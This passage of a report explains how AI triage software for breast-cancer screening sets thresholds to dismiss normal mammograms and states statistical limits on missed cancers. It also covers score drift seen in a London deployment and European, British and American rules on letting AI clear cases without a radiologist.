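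The AI scores each image and gives the examination the highest of those scores. It dismisses the examination only if that score falls below a threshold. At the start of each round of training, the software uses a separate set of images to find the highest threshold that would keep cancer rare among dismissed images. The training then penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below that threshold or only slightly above it. Recalculating the threshold, rather than keeping it fixed, helped the AI dismiss more examinations, raising the share from 15.5% to 19.7% in one dataset and from 9.9% to 14.3% in another.

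After training, the team used a fifth of the examinations to choose a final threshold that sent at least 98% of cancers to a radiologist. It then applied that threshold once to the other four fifths and calculated a 99% upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed cases. If the true rate were at this limit, the team would find so few cancers among those cases only 1% of the time. With no cancers among n dismissed cases, the limit is about 4.6/n, a stricter version of the rule of three.

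| | Newfoundland dataset | RSNA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations in the final test | 4,797 | 9,530 |
| With cancer | 119 (2.5%) | 389 (4.1%) |
| Dismissed | 947 (19.7%) | 1,364 (14.3%) |
| Cancers among those dismissed | 1 | 6 |
| 99% upper limit on the cancer rate | 0.70% | 1.06% |

(The numbers of dismissed examinations and dismissed cancers follow from the published percentages.)

Both limits are too high to be useful in ordinary screening. A rate of 0.70% is 7 per 1,000, but only 6 in 1,000 women had cancer in this report's introductory example, so software that dismissed enough of those women at random could meet the same limit. The dismissed group would probably contain less cancer in ordinary screening than in these datasets, which contain far more cancer than usual. But to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 46,000 dismissed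 examinations with no cancers.

The limit is valid only under several assumptions:

- Each case must be an independent observation. Shafie and colleagues therefore calculate it for whole examinations, because four images of one woman are not four separate pieces of evidence.
- The developer must fix the threshold before looking at the test results. Trying several thresholds and reporting the best one would make the limit too optimistic.
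- The diagnoses must be right. In the RSNA dataset, a cancer counts only if it followed an abnormal screening result, so the calculation leaves out cancers that the original readers missed. Verification bias can thus affect the limit itself.
- Future patients and images must resemble those in the test. A new X-ray machine, a software update or a different mix of women could raise the cancer rate among dismissed cases without changing the published limit.

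The team pooled predictions from five separately trained models, so its limits do not describe any single model that a hospital could install. It also chose the threshold for the Newfoundland data using a fifth of that data, which contained only 30 cancers. Missing one would have meant keeping less than 97% of them, so the lowest-scoring cancer determined the threshold.

The team trained a model on the RSNA data and tested it on Newfoundland's, using a new threshold chosen from local cases. The model dismissed 13% of examinations, with an upper limit of 1.06%. This suggests that the training method can work on images from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that one service can use another's threshold unchanged. Shafie and colleagues warn against treating the limit as a guarantee of future clinical safety.

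### What changed when Google's system went live

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites in 2023, where it read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. They had set its flagging thresholds using mammograms from 2016. Within about two weeks, the system was flagging far more women than planned, so they raised the thresholds.

| | First service | Second service |
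|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones as well as it had on the old mammograms (area under the curve 0.98 in both). But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated the same groups. The area under the curve, the standard accuracy measure, would not have revealed the problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

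This shift caused extra recalls, which a service notices quickly. A shift towards lower scores could be more dangerous and harder to notice, because the AI would close more cases and the service might welcome the lighter workload. Counting missed cancers would not give an early warning. The 3,678 cases read with the original thresholds probably included about 29 screen-detected cancers. If the AI's sensitivity for these had fallen from 91% to 80%, it would have missed about six instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

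A service therefore needs to track the share of cases the AI closes, separately for each site and type of machine. Normal variation makes even this difficult. Kelly's team saw large week-to-week changes in both the women screened and the recall rates.

### Where AI may close a case alone

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that its breast-screening software, which radiologists used in PRAIM, had European certification to report a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the system does not classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The certification lets Vara market the system for this use, but screening programmes do not have to adopt it.

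Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in X-ray equipment, recall rates and cancer detection at each site. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reports that the system can stop the AI from closing cases if these measures go outside preset limits, and return the examinations to radiologists. Such a system could catch a shift like the one in London within days. But recall and detection rates do not include cancers in women whose cases the AI has closed, so a programme would still need audits and follow-up.

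The European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), had been more cautious a year earlier. They state that commercial AI tools at best help radiologists, who may always overrule them. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided the service monitors recall, biopsy and detection rates. *MASAI*'s interval cancer results have since appeared, but a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial, so the results do not test closing cases without one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, also concludes that there is not yet evidence for replacing radiologists altogether.

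In Britain, AI can support the trained human operators who evaluate X-ray images but cannot legally replace them. The NHS's *Complying with ionising radiation medical exposure regulations* explains that only those operators can be responsible for the evaluation. The breast screening programme requires two human readers, as Kelly and colleagues note. Even if the EDITH trial leads the programme to drop one of them, the law would still require a human to be responsible for evaluating the images.

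The Royal College of Radiologists calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", though it expects such systems could play a larger part in time. It wants a single national system through which doctors can report AI errors and receive warnings from other hospitals. It also wants a national discussion of who is liable for AI mistakes, including whether the manufacturer should bear sole responsibility if no doctor was involved.

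British rules on medical AI may change. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the medicines regulator recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they prove safe in use, with monitoring for as long as hospitals use them (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for medical AI, provided that human oversight is meaningful. The government has not yet responded.

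In the United States, letting AI close a case would usually remove the only human reader. Under the official description of one triage product, MammoSightAI, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the software may move suspicious cases up the worklist, but the radiologist remains responsible for reviewing every examination. This condition applies to one product and does not establish a general American rule.

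American radiologists' organisations have opposed going further. The American College of Radiology and RSNA once asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. The college's more recent comments to the FDA, in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (early 2026), support continuous monitoring after installation and a clear definition of who is qualified to use the software.
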